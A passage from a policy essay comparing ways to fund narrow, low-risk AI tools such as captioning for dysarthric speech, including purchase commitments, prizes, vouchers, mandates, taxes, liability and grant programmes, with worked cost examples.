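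Payment per user does suit tools whose users have little money. In the earlier minority-language example, a tool costs $2 million and its developer can collect $150 from each of 10,000 users. If a public fund added $60 per user, revenue would rise from $1.5 million to $2.1 million and the developer could go ahead, at a public cost of $600,000. If only 5,000 people wanted the tool, the developer would receive $1.05 million and lose money. That risk gives the developer a reason to check demand before building, which a grant covering the full cost would not.

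Only a few such commitments have followed the first. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, blames their high price, the time it takes to design them and a lack of institutions to run them. But its list of schemes ready for funding includes one for water-quality sensors that would cost only about $12 million. The writer runs the group that designed them. A commitment for captions in one language could cost even less.

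### Prizes

A prize rewards the first or best product that meets a target, regardless of how many people use it. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* suggests linking prizes to a shared test, so that every competitor attempts the same real task. Captioning suits this approach because judges can score each program on recordings that no competitor has seen.

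Teams competing for a prize have to cover their own costs until they win. A team that must spend $2 million for a one-in-four chance of winning needs a prize of at least $8 million to break even on average, and it needs the $2 million up front. A large company can raise that money more easily than a charity or a university group. Hopenhayn and Squintani also warn that several teams may spend money on the same work.

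AI also changes so fast that a general model might reach the target before any specialist does. The sponsor would then pay for an improvement that would have happened anyway. The sponsor could instead require entrants to beat the best general model available on the day of judging by a set margin, such as making half as many errors on dysarthric speech.

### Exclusive rights and vouchers

Exclusivity costs the government nothing up front, but it would work badly for most software. A seven-year exclusive right to sell captions in Welsh would keep out better programs during years when the technology might improve enormously. Officials would also have to decide whether a general assistant that can transcribe Welsh violated that right. Exclusivity lets a company charge more, which helps little if the users cannot pay.

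A company that develops a drug for a tropical disease or a rare childhood disease can receive a priority review voucher, which entitles another drug to a faster FDA review, with a target of six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it. GAO's *Drug Development* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers by September 2019, and that companies had sold 17 of them for between $67 million and $350 million.

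The few studies GAO found suggested that vouchers had little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. Companies that can earn millions from a voucher also have reason to praise the scheme.

Congress let the voucher programme for rare childhood diseases lapse in December 2024, then revived it in February 2026 to run until September 2029, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). The law that revived it also orders GAO to study the programme's effectiveness, according to the law firm Akin. Vouchers remain valuable. In 2026 Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $190 million, and RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M* reports another sale at a similar price.

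A voucher for AI would work only if companies faced a queue they would pay to skip, and makers of captioning software face none. If governments began testing frontier models before release, as Amodei proposes, frontier labs might pay a great deal for faster testing, and makers of narrow tools could earn vouchers for it and sell them to the labs. But this would rush the riskiest systems through safety checks, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who supports narrow tools because they are safer.

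### Mandates and public purchasing

Captioning rules created customers for captioning companies by making broadcasters pay for captions. A similar rule could require universities to caption lectures for students with unusual speech as well as those with typical speech. Mandates work less well when the people who need a tool have no employer, school or broadcaster that could reasonably pay for it.

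Governments are also large customers. Public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries comes to about $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development. The center advises governments to check first whether a product exists. If it does, they can compare the evidence for competing versions. If not, they can hire a company to build it, or offer a reward if no company is active in the field. Asking for bids on a finished product that nobody sells yet is likely to waste a government's effort.

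The contract must also specify the right measure of performance. Suppose a captioning program gets 3% of words wrong for 98 speakers and 50% wrong for two speakers with dysarthria. Its average error rate is about 3.9%, so it would pass a contract that required less than 5%, even though it fails the people with the greatest need. A separate target for each group would prevent this.

### Taxes and liability for general systems

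Economists' usual remedy for an unpriced harm is a tax equal to the harm. A tax on general systems would discourage excessive investment in them, but it would not make narrow tools profitable. The minority-language tool would still lose $500,000. It might lose more if it ran on a frontier lab's model and the lab passed the tax on through higher fees. Officials would also need an estimate of catastrophic risk to set the rate, and experts disagree enormously about how large that risk is.

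Liability lets courts set the amount owed after the harm has happened, so nobody has to estimate it in advance. For ordinary errors, liability may change less than expected. In Tsoy's economic model, making the provider of a general AI model liable for accidents produced results similar to those without liability, perhaps because the provider and its customers already share such costs when they negotiate fees. Minimum safety standards did increase spending on safety, but strict ones also reduced profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

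Liability has a more basic limit in a catastrophe, because a lab cannot pay more than it owns. A government could require labs to carry insurance, so that they pay for some of the risk before anything goes wrong. But insurers would have as much trouble estimating the risk as tax officials would, and might refuse to cover the worst cases.

### Deciding which tools qualify

Any subsidy for narrow, low-risk tools requires someone to decide which tools qualify. Specialised agencies could do this in their own fields, such as the FDA for medical software and the FCC for captions. Because risk depends on how people use a tool, the agencies would have to certify a use rather than a technology. A transcription program might qualify when sold to universities but not when sold to a police force that intercepts phone calls.

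The criteria for a reward need to be clear. In a separate voucher scheme, FDA officials awarded 22 vouchers to products that matched five broad national priorities. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reports that experts had consistently questioned how officials chose the winners. The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner left in May, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026), although the health department says the pilot is continuing. A toolmaker deciding on a three-year project could not rely on such a reward.

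Tools built on general models should probably qualify for the subsidy if customers can use them for only one job, since excluding them would rule out many of the cheapest tools. But the subsidy should not cover fees for the general model. If a company spends $3 million on those fees and $1 million on recordings and testing, a 25% credit on everything would pay $1 million, three quarters of it for the fees. A 25% credit on recordings and testing alone would pay $250,000. This restriction matters more if a frontier lab owns the toolmaker, because without it the lab could raise its fees to collect a larger credit.

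Companies would also split products to claim more subsidies, as drug companies have split diseases. Santoro expects this to become easier for drugs as AI makes new candidates cheap. It is easier still for software, because a company could sell one assistant as ten apps, for captions, minutes, translation and so on, and claim a subsidy for each. Officials could treat all apps that share a model and most of their code as one product. They would also have to watch for tools that add functions after qualifying. If a captioning app added email and calendar functions a year later, for example, the company should have to repay the subsidy.

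Some of these difficulties disappear if the aim is simply to help users. A fund that pays for accurate captions of dysarthric speech can pay whoever produces them, including a frontier lab. It needs a way to test the captions, but it needs to define "narrow" only if it also aims to shift money away from general systems.

### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

Several funders already support narrow tools, mostly through grants. The largest new one is Current AI, a foundation that launched in February 2025 with $400 million from France, technology companies and charities. Its founder, Martin Tisné, told Fortune (2025) that it would support smaller models for specific uses, partly because they are easier to deploy safely. It has other aims, such as supporting open-source AI. Even if it spent all $400 million on narrow tools, that would be about 0.1% of private investment in AI in 2025.

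The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $75.8 million to 149 public-interest AI projects in 13 countries, according to BriefGlance's *Beyond the AI Race* (2025). The average grant was about $509,000, almost exactly the shortfall in the minority-language example. Some grants support institutions rather than tools. The foundation planned to expand this work in 2026.

The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), through its AI Commons for Global Health, offers free designs for software that helps doctors make decisions, methods for testing whether such software works in a particular setting, and advice for governments that want to buy it. These resources could lower the fixed cost for many toolmakers at once.

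Information about the results of grant programs is much harder to find than information about their budgets. The number of grants does not show how many people use the tools, or whether developers would have built them anyway. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among applicants of similar quality, then checking two years later how many of the rejected projects had gone ahead. If most had, the grants were probably paying for projects that would have happened without them.

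### Matching the remedy to the cause

If a tool has too few users, its fixed cost is the main obstacle. Payments per user do not help much. For example, $60 for each of 500 users comes to only $30,000. A grant or a public contract can cover the fixed cost directly, and free general models can reduce it. Officials should still compare the cost with what the tool would be worth to its users, unless they are funding it for reasons of fairness.

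If a tool has many users who cannot pay, a purchase commitment or a mandate is a better choice. Under either one, the developer earns revenue only when people use the tool, so it has a reason to make the tool useful. The payments should depend on accuracy for each group of users, and they should fall as development gets cheaper.

Where the obstacle is a lack of data, as with dysarthric speech, a funder should pay for recordings and publish them with the speakers' consent. Frontier labs could also use the recordings, but this is a drawback only for a funder that wants to slow those labs down.

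If general systems cause harm that their developers don't pay for, the remedy is taxes, compulsory insurance or safety rules that apply to those systems. Subsidizing a narrow tool such as captioning software would still leave a frontier lab paying nothing for the risks it creates.
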